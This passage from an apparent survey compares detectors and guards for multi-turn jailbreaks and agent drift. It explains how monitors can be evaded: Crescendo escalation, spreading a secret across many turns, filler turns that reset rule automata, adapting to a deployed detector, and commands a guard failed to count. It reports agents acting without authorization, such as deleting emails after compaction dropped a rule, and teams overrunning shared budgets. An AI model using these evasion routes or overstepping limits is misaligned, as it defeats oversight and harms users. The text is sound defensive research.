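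Conversation length may also have helped. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four, so even a program that only counted turns would probably do better than chance. The authors work at HighFlame, which sells guardrails.

DeepContext's encoder works on user messages, while Crescendo depends on the model's replies. If the memory contains nothing from the replies, "make that more detailed" looks the same after a cake recipe as after a partial set of instructions for a weapon.

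### Attention over messages

The detector that Hu, Salih and colleagues propose reads both sides of the conversation. It avoids the cost of a full rereading by working at two levels. An encoder with 278 million parameters first reads each message separately, up to 256 tokens. It produces one summary vector for the message and a vector for every token. A smaller transformer with four layers then processes the conversation using two operations:

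- Self-attention compares the summaries with one another, which can reveal a pattern such as a return to a topic after a refusal.
- Cross-attention goes back to the token vectors, so that the detector can use particular words from any message.

Encoding 24 full messages separately takes about 1.6 million token comparisons per layer, compared with 37.7 million for encoding them together. Each cross-attention layer adds about 0.15 million. The summaries contain 18,432 numbers, but the token vectors contain another 4.7 million, so this memory is much larger than DeepContext's.

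On a test set of 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 harmless conversations, the detector had a recall of 92.1%, a false-positive rate of 2.8% and an F1 of 0.94. The paper reports an F1 of 0.87 for the closest competitor, Claude Opus 4.7, but the recall and precision it reports for that model give 0.84. The 0.87 matches the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting jailbreaks and one for recognizing harmless conversations, so the detector's lead in F1 for detecting jailbreaks is about 0.10 rather than 0.07.

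Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.987 |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% | 0.980 |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% | 0.967 |
| Average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.960 |

The last version ignores the order of the messages, since an average is the same in any order. It still ranks attacks above harmless conversations 96% of the time, so most of the attacks in this test can be recognized from their content without using order. Recall falls more because it depends on a fixed threshold, and a different threshold might have suited the simpler model better.

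The researchers also found that the full model gives later messages up to 16 times as much cross-attention in jailbreaks as in harmless conversations. They interpret this as an implicit "escalation detector". But they required only that each conversation have at least four messages, so if the jailbreaks in the sample tended to be longer, that alone would give them more attention at late positions.

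The detector keeps only the last 24 messages (12 turns), but the test included conversations of up to 102 messages. If an attacker obtains the first letter of the password and then chats for 12 turns, the detector no longer has the message containing that letter. Attacks like this, which split a task into innocent-looking questions, are also rare in the training set. They make up only 2,095 of its 48,339 jailbreaks (about 4%), while half of the jailbreaks disguise the request with a false role or purpose.

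All the authors work at Zscaler, a security company that sells guardrails. They built the test set themselves, partly from synthetic conversations, and several of its harmless sources also appear in the training set. They removed overlapping conversations, but their model was still trained on similar material, and the Claude models may not have been.

### Predicting the next step

NBF-LLM, from a separate team whose first author is also named Hu, uses an idea from control theory called a barrier function. The function gives every state of a system a number whose sign shows whether the state is safe. A robot near a ledge can use one to reject any movement that would take it over the edge.

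For a conversation, the state is an embedding of the dialogue so far. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses NBF-LLM as a baseline, a neural network learns the barrier function and filters out turns it predicts would move the conversation into the unsafe region. Unlike CUSUM, which needs enough evidence to build up first, a barrier function can reject a turn because of the state it would lead to.

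The prediction depends on how the model under attack tends to reply. The training data came from four kinds of multi-turn attack, including Crescendo, against GPT-3.5-turbo. *TRACE* used the released version of the network to protect Llama-3.1-8B. A current model may refuse, comply or change the subject at different points than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so a conversation with it may not follow the paths the network learned.

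### Explicit rules over time

SpecGuard uses rules that people can read, which makes its alarms easier to explain than those of a learned memory. Its first stage searches each turn for 15 kinds of facts: six about the user's message, seven about the reply and two about the history. For example, it checks whether the user states a harmful objective and whether the reply contains procedural detail. It finds these facts with 52 fixed text-matching rules and six more that connect a request to an earlier one.

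The second stage applies ten rules about forbidden combinations. Four concern a single turn and six concern two consecutive turns. One of the six looks for this sequence:

1. The user states a harmful objective.
2. In the next turn, the user asks the model to continue, and the reply provides substantive, usable detail without an effective refusal.

A finite automaton, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states, checks each rule. For this rule, it waits in the first of three states, moves to the second when the user expresses a harmful objective, and moves to the third if the next turn completes the pattern. Otherwise it returns to the first state, or stays in the second if the new turn also expresses a harmful objective.

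The four single-turn rules need two states each and the others need three, so the automata together have 11,664 possible combinations of states. The current combination fits in 14 bits. SpecGuard also has to store earlier objectives and the text that supports each fact.

An attacker could try to reset the three-state automaton by asking about the weather between the two steps. The facts about history can address this by recording that the present request refers to an objective from an earlier turn, which lets other rules connect distant turns. This works only if the text-matching rules recognize the reference.

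Every rule requires evidence from the reply, so a harmful request that the model refuses doesn't trigger an alarm. In live use, SpecGuard holds each reply until the check is complete and releases it only if no rule matches. When a rule matches, SpecGuard saves the rule, the turns and the supporting text in a record that an auditor can replay.

Li and colleagues report that SpecGuard outperformed representative open-source guard models on multi-turn benchmarks while keeping false positives under control. The replay is useful evidence in a dispute, but it only confirms that the program applied its rules correctly to the facts it recorded. If text matching extracted the wrong facts from a message, the replay will repeat the mistake. A rule that begins with a stated objective also has difficulty with attacks that never state their purpose, such as when a player collects the letters of a password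 and has no reason to announce the plan.

### A threshold with a guarantee

All of these detectors need an alarm threshold, which designers often choose by trial and error. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) presents a method for choosing the threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The method works with any score that falls as a conversation looks more dangerous, and the system ends the conversation when the score drops to the threshold.

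To set the threshold, a designer collects a calibration set of attacks and marks the last turn at which each one could still be stopped in time. The designer then chooses the lowest threshold that stops enough of them by that turn. With n calibration attacks and a target share γ, the detector must stop at least (n + 1) × γ attacks in time. For example, with 99 attacks and a target of 90%, it must stop at least 90.

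The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose we add one new attack to the 99 and order all 100 by how high the threshold must be to stop them. If the new attack comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be at any position in this order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 easiest to stop, and the chosen threshold stops all of those.

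The guarantee formally assumes that whole conversations are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker can adapt to every reply without breaking the guarantee, provided the attackers in the calibration conversations did so too. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring randomly selected teams to attack the model.

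The 90% guarantee fails when attackers adapt to the detector. Once Conf-Guard is running, people can learn which conversations it stops and design new ones that it doesn't. These new conversations don't come from the same source as the calibration set, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Recalibrating on the new attacks restores the guarantee only until attackers change their methods again.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee has several limits:

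- It applies to one conversation at a time. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.
- It is an average over all attacks. If Crescendo makes up 5% of the calibration set, the detector could miss every Crescendo attack and still meet a 90% target.
- It doesn't limit false alarms. Ending every conversation before the first reply would satisfy it, and with fewer than nine calibration attacks, that is the only way to guarantee 90%.

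Whether the system is usable therefore depends on how good the score is. Zhang and colleagues combine existing jailbreak classifiers with a measure of how unusual a turn is compared with harmless ones. In tests with an automated attacker, the guarantee held, and the system stopped fewer harmless conversations with the combined scores than with the classifiers alone.

The guarantee holds for any score chosen independently of the calibration set, including one from a classifier that considers only the current turn, so it doesn't show whether memory helps. A designer could also use Conf-Guard to set the threshold for CUSUM by reversing the sign of CUSUM's total.

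### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic uses a form of full rereading on conversations with its own models. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, described the system in October. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction that asks the model to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment records:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
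- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation to answer the user. Its intermediate results are still in the KV cache, so it only has to process the new instruction and write a short assessment. The system adds less than 2% to the computation needed for ordinary use, while a separate safety model can take nearly a quarter of the total, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Users don't see the assessment, and it isn't added to the conversation the model reads at the next turn.

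On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1% in both cases. The stronger classifier was a language model given a written prompt.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained the ability in two stages. First, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to example conversations, and Claude learned to produce similar assessments. The training counted errors only in the assessment, so that Claude wouldn't learn to imitate the harmful parts of the examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments for having a valid format, giving the right verdict, category and subcategory, correctly stating whether Claude had refused, and assigning a priority close to Mythos Preview's.

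Larger models did better. Of the four sizes tested, the smallest found about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both with 1% false positives. Claude also recognized kinds of misuse missing from its training examples. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, recall on those subjects hardly fell. SpecGuard's fixed text-matching rules can't generalize like this.

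Anthropic doesn't rely on self-assessment to block replies. In a test where self-assessment was used this way, attackers still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 79% without it. A block shows the attacker which message triggered it, so the attacker can try variations until one works.

Instead, the system stores the flags without telling the user and groups them by organization every night. Accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to a safety team. This grouping is a second kind of memory, and it makes a 1% false-positive rate more manageable. If a harmless account has 20 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 0.1%. A real detector's errors aren't independent, though, and a security researcher's legitimate work could produce many flags in a day. Administrators can reduce this problem by labeling the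 assessment instruction with the systems the researcher has permission to test.

Grouping by organization also connects the fragments of an attack split across sessions in one account. It can't connect fragments sent through unrelated accounts, and each fragment must still look suspicious enough to be flagged.

According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse since June that other methods missed. In one case described by 凤凰网, one customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. In another, a group used Claude to write scripts for investment scams. The system also recorded cases in which Claude, acting as an agent, took actions its user hadn't authorized.

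In the blog post *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, software developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) objects that the model judging the conversation is the one the attacker may already have persuaded. O'Shei writes that small moderation models reason less well but are at least "isolated from" the jailbreak that worked on the main model. The objection is plausible, especially for a gradual attack that has established a false role or purpose over many turns, because the model would have to recognize as false a story it had just accepted in its reply. O'Shei recommends adding fixed controls that the model can't bypass by argument. A similar problem would arise if the model were deceptive, since its assessment could be deceptive too.

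Any stateful detector also has to keep data, which some customers don't allow. In November, Anthropic began a public test of a system for business customers whose conversations it doesn't retain. According to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), the system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

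### Agreement is not recall

Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that another classifier flagged. 凤凰网 presents this figure as the share of violations that self-assessment catches. The two shares would be equal only if the other classifier flagged all harmful conversations and no others.

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier flags 800 conversations, of which 600 are harmful, and misses the other 400 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 624 (78%) of those 800, plus 992 (1%) of the 99,200 that the classifier passed.

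The published figures would fit a true recall for self-assessment anywhere from 42% to 100%. In the worst case, the 624 repeated flags include all 200 of the classifier's mistakes, and the 992 others are all harmless. Self-assessment would then have found 424 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. In the best case, the 624 include all 600 harmful conversations the classifier found, and the 992 include all 400 it missed. Self-assessment would then have found all 1,000, even though the comparison counts those 400 as false positives.

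The measure overstates recall when both systems miss the same harms. Claude learned its assessments from a stronger model, so if that model and the reference classifier both overlook a type of harm, the measure won't count those misses. Some misuse was found only by self-assessment, which is evidence that the two systems don't share every blind spot, but it doesn't show how much self-assessment missed. To estimate true recall, people would have to review a random sample of conversations, including ones that neither system flagged.

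### Why the scores can't be ranked

The table lists what each detector keeps from the conversation and the main result its developers report. Opus 4.7 is the example of a large model used as a classifier.

| Detector | What it keeps | Cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 as a classifier | The transcript | Reading by a large model | Recall 78.3%, false positives 5.8% |
| CUSUM | One number | One addition per turn, plus a per-turn classifier | Depends on the per-turn classifier |
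| DeepContext | 6,144 numbers | 19 milliseconds per turn | Recall 83%, false positives about 3.5% |
| Hierarchical attention | Vectors for the last 24 messages | One encoding per message, plus a small transformer | Recall 92.1%, false positives 2.8% |
| SpecGuard | The states of ten rules, with supporting facts | Text matching and rule updates | Better than the open-source guard models tested |
| Conf-Guard | Whatever its score requires | The cost of the score | Stops a chosen share of attacks like those in the calibration set |
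| Self-assessment | The conversation, already in the model's cache | Less than 2% more computation | Repeats 78% of a stronger classifier's flags, false positives 1% |

Only the results for Opus 4.7 and the hierarchical detector come from the same test. DeepContext was tested on different attacks and different harmless conversations, and the two studies share no baseline model that would allow their scores to be compared.

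F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the test. Attacks made up 21% of DeepContext's test and 42% of the hierarchical detector's. If DeepContext kept the same recall and false-positive rate on a test with 42% attacks, its F1 would rise from 0.84 to about 0.88.

The definition of an attack varies too. In the hierarchical detector's test, some sources label a conversation a jailbreak if the user attempted one, and others only if the model complied. A detector that flags failed attempts would be scored as correct on the first kind of source and wrong on the second. SpecGuard, which requires evidence from the reply, would have the opposite problem.

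## Agents that drift from their task

Detectors for conversations have to infer what a user wants from free text. An agent's run also contains free text, but it produces typed state as well, which consists of values with a fixed format and meaning, such as a budget's balance, a permission's holder, a file's version or a customer's identifier. A program can compare two such values exactly, without an embedding or a judge model. The check in *Sheaf-Guarded Updates* worked far better on exact records than on ordinary language, so agent runs should be easier to check than conversations.

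Typed state records what an agent did, but often not what it should have done. For example, a log can record that an agent deleted ten emails, while only a sentence in the prompt indicates that the user wanted to keep them. The usefulness of an exact comparison therefore depends on the kind of failure. An agent can start to pursue a different goal, lose an instruction, or stay on task but exceed a limit it shares with others.

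### Drift of goal

*Technical Report* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* measures it in a simulated stock market, where the agent must either maximize profit or minimize emissions. The two goals conflict, so the score only has to compare two amounts of money:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) ÷ total budget

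An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The score is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones.

In one experiment, the agents had to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Ten steps after the switch, newer models replaced GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted. Most of them recognized the new goal and invested new money correctly, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. A detector that checked each purchase would have missed this drift, which was visible in the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

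The score is exact because the researchers decided in advance which stocks serve which goal. Nobody has such a list for a task like "write a useful market report". Unclear instructions can also cause behavior that looks like drift. In a related experiment, GPT-5-mini held to its goal consistently only when the prompt said explicitly that the budget to invest included existing stocks.

### Loss of context

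A long run can fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The software around the model then usually has the model summarize the work so far and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can remove instructions.

In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent obeyed at first. A summary of the conversation then left out this condition and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

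*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rules were lost from summaries in long programming tasks. The agents had to recreate a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

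Models with large context windows scored about the same however often compaction occurred, because they could reread their work on disk, but the rules existed only in the prompt. In real user sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

A sheaf that compares the prompt with the summary can easily miss a rule that the summary leaves out. If the restriction maps keep only the subjects that both texts mention, they discard that rule, and what remains of the two texts agrees. To catch the omission, a program needs a list of the rules and has to check that each one is still in the summary.

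It is simpler to keep the rules out of the summary and add them back unchanged, which *Governance Decay* (2026) calls constraint pinning. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one set of tests, compaction kept only 17% of user constraints on average, while extracting and pinning them separately preserved most. Pinning also matters for security, because an attacker can influence the summary so that it omits a legitimate rule, an attack described in *Governance Decay*.

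Typed state helps with a similar loss in long-term memory. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the system stored a claim without its source's limits on how the agent could use the claim. Labeling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

### Teams that share a budget

A team of agents can exceed a shared limit even if every agent remembers its instructions, as in Heng's experiment, where the agents shared a limit of 20 command runs. The experiment used TeamBench, a benchmark that divides the work among one agent that plans, one that carries out the plan and one that reviews what was done. All the agents used gpt-6-sol, and Heng ran each version five times.

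| What the team had | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| No running total | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| A live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| A program that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 | No more than 20 |

The live count reduced overruns but rarely prevented them. With only five runs, the 95% interval for the true share of teams that exceed the limit despite the count is about 28% to nearly 100%. The result for the enforced limit doesn't depend on sample size in the same way, because the program refuses the 21st command. Enforcement didn't noticeably slow the work. Average progress on the task was 0.874 out of 1 with it and 0.860 without.

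In an earlier trial, a guard program of this kind made no difference to the results. It counted entries in an internal ledger, but the teams ran between 22 and 67 shell commands that the ledger didn't include.

Comparing the agents' records with one another would not have revealed the problem, as with Heng's two agents that each spend 6 from a budget of 10.

### Collisions that pairwise checks miss

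Heng's best evidence for checking loops comes from identifiers. An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a subject, and matching software links entries from different ontologies that mean the same thing. Heng examined public results for seven ontologies about academic conferences. A collision occurs when a chain of "same as" links, each of which can look reasonable on its own, connects two different entries in one ontology, such as "Author" and "Author of paper".

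Of 45 complete networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained a collision that no pairwise check could find. In 2025, five of seven systems produced one. In the 2025 networks, 41.7% of the links on chains with a collision were missing from a human-curated reference, compared with 27% of other links. A collision is therefore only weak evidence that any particular link on the chain is wrong.

Heng then gave agents 40 matching tasks that contained such conflicts. A single agent that saw all the links resolved every conflict. When a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies, conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 merged results. A check of the whole network found all nine, but a pairwise check found none.

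Fixing the conflicts was less successful. The software sent each conflict to every agent on the chain, and each agent removed its own link. The agents removed 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, although removing one well-chosen link per conflict would have been enough. The average F1 of the final matches fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

These are real gluing failures between agents, and typed identifiers make them easy to detect. But a standard grouping algorithm can also find them by putting linked entries in the same group and checking each group for two entries from the same ontology. The single agent with the full view worked as a hub and needed no extra check.

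### Changes that don't last

A check of the current action can miss something that happened after an earlier one. Heng studied this with τ²-bench Telecom, in which a simulated customer controls a phone and an agent controls the phone company's settings. In three altered tasks, the system silently undid a change the agent had made. Heng ran each task five times with each kind of guard, for 15 runs per guard.

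The average score was 0.00 without a guard, 0.07 with a conventional guard that checked company policy whenever the agent made a change, and 1.00 with Heng's software. The software recorded that the change was supposed to last, detected that it had disappeared and sent the agent one notice. The agent then made the change again in all 15 runs.

The notice worked because it supplied a missing fact. In another of Heng's experiments, a model had to name the current version of a setting from a log whose last event was hidden. It was right in 12 to 17 of 40 tasks, depending on how much it reasoned, and in all 40 when it was given the answer in one sentence. In a follow-up with Claude Haiku 5.5, the model named the version from before the hidden event in 76 of 80 tasks. It apparently assumed that nothing had changed, an assumption that is wrong when a system silently undoes an agent's work.

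The difference between 1.00 and 0.07 applies only to these silent reversals. When the altered tasks instead broke a condition that the conventional guard already checked, both guards stopped every violation and both scored 0.86. Other experiments produced similar ties:

- In a data pipeline, a source was replaced by a new version with the same value. Checks of current values missed this in all eight cases, while an ordinary dependency tracker and Heng's software caught it every time.
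- In an aircraft design problem, four engineering programs had to agree on shared values. A classical numerical method and Heng's software both reached agreement in all 86 cases, with the same amount of work.

Heng predicted these ties and adds that an ordinary program that continually compares the actual settings with the intended ones would also match the telecom result. Performance in these experiments depends on whether the software stores the relevant fact, and a conventional tool that stores it does just as well.

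The evidence has several limits. Heng is the paper's only author and works at a company, Tote AI. The budget, telecom and ontology experiments with agents used one model, and Heng ran each version of each budget or telecom task five times. Heng inserted the failures in the telecom tasks, so the telecom results don't show how often such failures occur in practice.

These failures are also unintentional, whereas an attacker would look for actions that the guard doesn't count, such as the shell commands that the first budget guard missed by accident.

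### Scores for drift

In 2025, *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduced the Intent Drift Score, which is meant to measure drift without a list of every limit and identifier. It combines signals about meaning, structure and time, and its correlation with human ratings of drift was above 0.82. The score is prefix-monotone, meaning it never falls as a conversation gets longer. This suits harm that can't be undone, such as a leaked password. But an agent that leaves its task briefly and then returns keeps its high score, while the stock-market score would go back to zero.

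A score also needs to allow for users who change their minds, which *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) calls "intent drift". In that paper, models scored 0.469 when users revised their requests and 0.734 in conversations of the same length without revisions. Agents already struggle to follow such revisions, and a detector that compares their behavior only with the first request would flag the agents that succeed.

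In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) questioned the assumption that drift keeps growing. At each turn, they compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, their reference for behaviour consistent with the goal. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ.

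The models rewrote texts under increasingly conflicting instructions, or played customers in simulated service conversations. Their divergence fluctuated around a stable level. To estimate this level, the researchers fitted a line:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, the divergence has an equilibrium at −a/b, where its expected change is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6.

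A negative b is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back towards its goal. If the divergence varied purely by chance around an average of 20, the reading after a 25 would usually be lower and the reading after a 15 would usually be higher, so b would be negative anyway. The results do suggest that drift doesn't have to keep growing, at least for small open models in short runs.

A stable level of drift isn't necessarily safe, either. If an agent discloses three customer records too many at every turn, its behaviour is constant, but after 20 turns it has disclosed 60 too many.

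Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, measure whether the messages in a system still depend on one another. Their first measure, closure, concerns whether the message that one stage sends is the one the next stage receives. The other measure, contribution, is the share of the remaining uncertainty about the next prompt that the model's reply removes:

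contribution = 1 − (uncertainty given the current prompt and the reply) ÷ (uncertainty given the current prompt alone)

If the current prompt leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the next one and the reply reduces this to 1.5 bits, the contribution is 0.25. When the researchers replaced replies with others from the same conversation, the measured contribution fell by between 87% and 92%, so the measure depends on which reply goes with which prompts.

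Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet a detector. The 58 conversations with a model all came from one person, and only 25 gave a clear reading for the model's replies. The logs also stored each message only once, as both the sent and the received version, so a failure of closure couldn't appear in them. An ordinary equality test could find one if the two stages were logged separately. Contribution may be a poor sign of manipulation, because an attacker who builds each message on the model's last reply keeps the conversation closely connected.

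### Unsafe advice that ranking scores hide

An agent can also score well while giving harmful advice. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed 23-step financial advice conversations for ten users. Seven models each went through every conversation twice, once with correct market data and once with manipulated risk scores and news headlines.

The researchers scored the recommendations with NDCG, a standard measure that is high when the most relevant items come first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.744 with correct data and 0.723 with manipulated data. Yet with manipulated data, products too risky for the user appeared in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model. In 1,563 of these turns, no model explicitly questioned the data's reliability.

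The manipulation only partly explains why unsuitable products appeared. With correct data, they still appeared in 46% to 78% of turns, partly because the models had only ten stocks to choose from. In 69 of 70 conversations with manipulated data, the first unsuitable product appeared at the first turn, so the failure wasn't gradual. "Drift" here means the difference between the manipulated and correct-data versions of a conversation, and a detector looking for gradual change would miss it.

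Because risk scores are typed data, a monitor can compare the score an agent received with the true one. Risk ran from 1 to 5, and a monitor that allowed a difference of 1 detected the full attack every time. The monitor missed manipulation that stayed within that tolerance, which still shifted recommendations 61% as much as the full attack did. It also missed manipulation that used only headlines.

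A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, tested eight models and found unsuitable products in 65% to 99% of turns. Manipulating only the current turn's data produced 95% of the violations, so remembering earlier turns would add little. Asking the agent to check its own work failed because it checked against the same manipulated data.

A different check detected the manipulation in at least 99% of turns on one leading model, but the recommendations were no more suitable. As with the live budget count, the information alone didn't change the agent's behavior. The study concludes that a safe system needs a suitability check based on data the agent cannot influence.

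### Permitted calls that disclose too much

Privacy limits combine the problems of memory and typed state. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) uses the term compositional privacy leakage for cases where harmless outputs reveal sensitive information only when combined. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent asked to summarize customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer records, reads emails containing personal details and saves the data to a working file. Each step is reasonable, but together they can lead to a violation.

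Suppose a company has 1,000 customers and lets an agent answer a supplier's questions about them. Each call may return up to four customer records, and the supplier may see the records of at most ten different customers. The agent attempts five calls, each within the four-record limit.

| Call | Customers returned | Total records | Different customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | 8 | 6 |
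| 3 | 5 to 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 to 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | 17 | 11 |

The fifth call breaks the limit, although it returns only one record.

A counter can store the total number of records and refuse any call that would take the total above ten. It needs only four bits to hold the values 0 to 10. The number of different customers can't exceed the number of records, so the counter never allows a violation. But it would refuse call 3, because 8 + 4 = 12, even though the supplier would have seen only eight customers. It would also refuse call 4 and then allow call 5.

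**A rule over the log** can count different customers instead. Before releasing a result, a program combines the customer identifiers in the result with those already in the log, and refuses the call if there are more than ten different customers. It allows the first four calls and refuses the fifth. *Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that enforce written rules while an agent runs. One of them, AgentSpec, prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of coding-agent cases.

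This rule can be enforced without the full log by storing ten customer identifiers of ten bits each, which takes 100 bits. The theoretical minimum is 78 bits, because there are about 2.7 × 10²³ permitted sets of customers and the memory must distinguish them all. For any two different sets, some series of later calls is allowed after one and forbidden after the other.

A full log is useful if the rules change. If the company later decides that no supplier may see both a customer's address and payment history, it can't tell from a list of identifiers which suppliers have seen what. In one of Heng's simulations, the rules changed during a purchasing project, but the software had kept only the information the original rules required. It wrongly accepted 3,961 actions under the old rules. When it applied the new rules to the same limited information, it wrongly blocked 2,618.

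The program also has to check and record each disclosure in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, if the supplier has already seen nine customers, two simultaneous calls could each pass the check with one new customer and bring the total to 11.

The result of **a sheaf check** depends on what the designer connects. If each call is a node and the edges compare the records that two calls share, all the copies match and the energy is zero. Call 5 has no edge because it shares no customers with the others. The five calls combine consistently into one list of 11 customers, so the check finds nothing wrong.

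The designer could add a hub and a policy node, as in the password example. The hub would hold one number per customer, set to 1 once the supplier has seen that customer's record. The calls determine the numbers for the customers they return, and the designer has to set the rest to 0. The energy is then 100 for 10 customers and 121 for 11, so a threshold of 110 gives the correct verdicts.

| Check | What it must store | Calls it refuses |
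|---|---|---|
| Counter | A total from 0 to 10 | 3 and 4 |
| Rule over the log | The log, or up to ten identifiers | 5 |
| Sheaf that compares calls | The records each call returned | None |
| Sheaf with a hub and a policy node | 1,000 numbers, plus the data from each call | 5 |

The sheaf with a hub gives the same verdicts as the rule over the log because both count distinct customers, but the sheaf stores more data to do so.

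All of these checks depend on identifiers. If the agent tells the supplier that the company's only customer over the age of 90 has cancelled, it may reveal who that person is without returning a record. *Trident* (2026) describes a monitor that measures disclosure in bits instead. It counts each reply as at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible replies, so a yes-or-no answer counts as at least one bit and a choice among eight regions as at least three. The monitor refuses a query that would push the total over a set limit. The count doesn't depend on the hidden answer, so a refusal doesn't reveal it. But the count also doesn't reflect how sensitive the answer is.

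Slow leaks may be less common than the example suggests. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), an adversary observed groups of agents for up to 20 turns. About 62% of the protected values that the agents disclosed after the first turn came out by the third, and later turns added little. The agents also disclosed some values through tool-call arguments and memory, so a counter attached only to messages would have missed them.

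## How to compare the detectors fairly

A detector can score well because of a difference between attacks and harmless conversations that exists only in one particular test. Detectors in published work have scored well because of the number of turns, the choice of harmless conversations, or a metric that doesn't account for how rare attacks are. A test of sheaves or contextuality has to rule out these explanations before anyone can attribute a good score to the mathematics.

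### When the number of turns gives the answer away

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict the outcome of an attack from the shape of the conversation. They turned each message into a vector and treated the conversation as a path through the vector space. They measured the path's total length, the distance between its ends, its average step size and how much it circles back. They also measured timing, such as the longest stretch over which a coordinate never rises.

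In the dataset, one language model carried out 7,525 Crescendo attacks of at most eight turns each against four targets, and about 70% succeeded. Two simple classifiers used the geometry to separate successful attacks from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.991.

Ozmen and Majumdar traced this score to the number of turns. An attack ended as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran for all eight. When the classifiers received the number of turns as a feature, it was the most important one. Without it, the AUROC stayed at 0.991, because the path's total length grows with every turn and carries the same information. A live monitor couldn't use either feature this way, because at turn 3 the conversation's final length is still unknown.

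To remove the effect of length, the researchers kept the 2,926 conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and how they turned text into vectors. They then hid the later turns and compared one of their classifiers with the guard model Llama Guard 4.

| Turns visible | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
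| AUROC from geometry | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of Llama Guard 4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Some signal is therefore present after two turns. To compare it with the effect of length, Ozmen and Majumdar converted each AUROC into d′, the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

An AUROC can be converted to d′ with the formula d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 gives a d′ of 3.35, and 0.70 gives 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared d′ values add up, so shape contributes 0.74² ÷ 3.35², or about 5%, and length contributes the other 95%. This split is rough because it assumes normal distributions, which the lengths of failed attacks don't follow (all had exactly eight turns), and because the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations.

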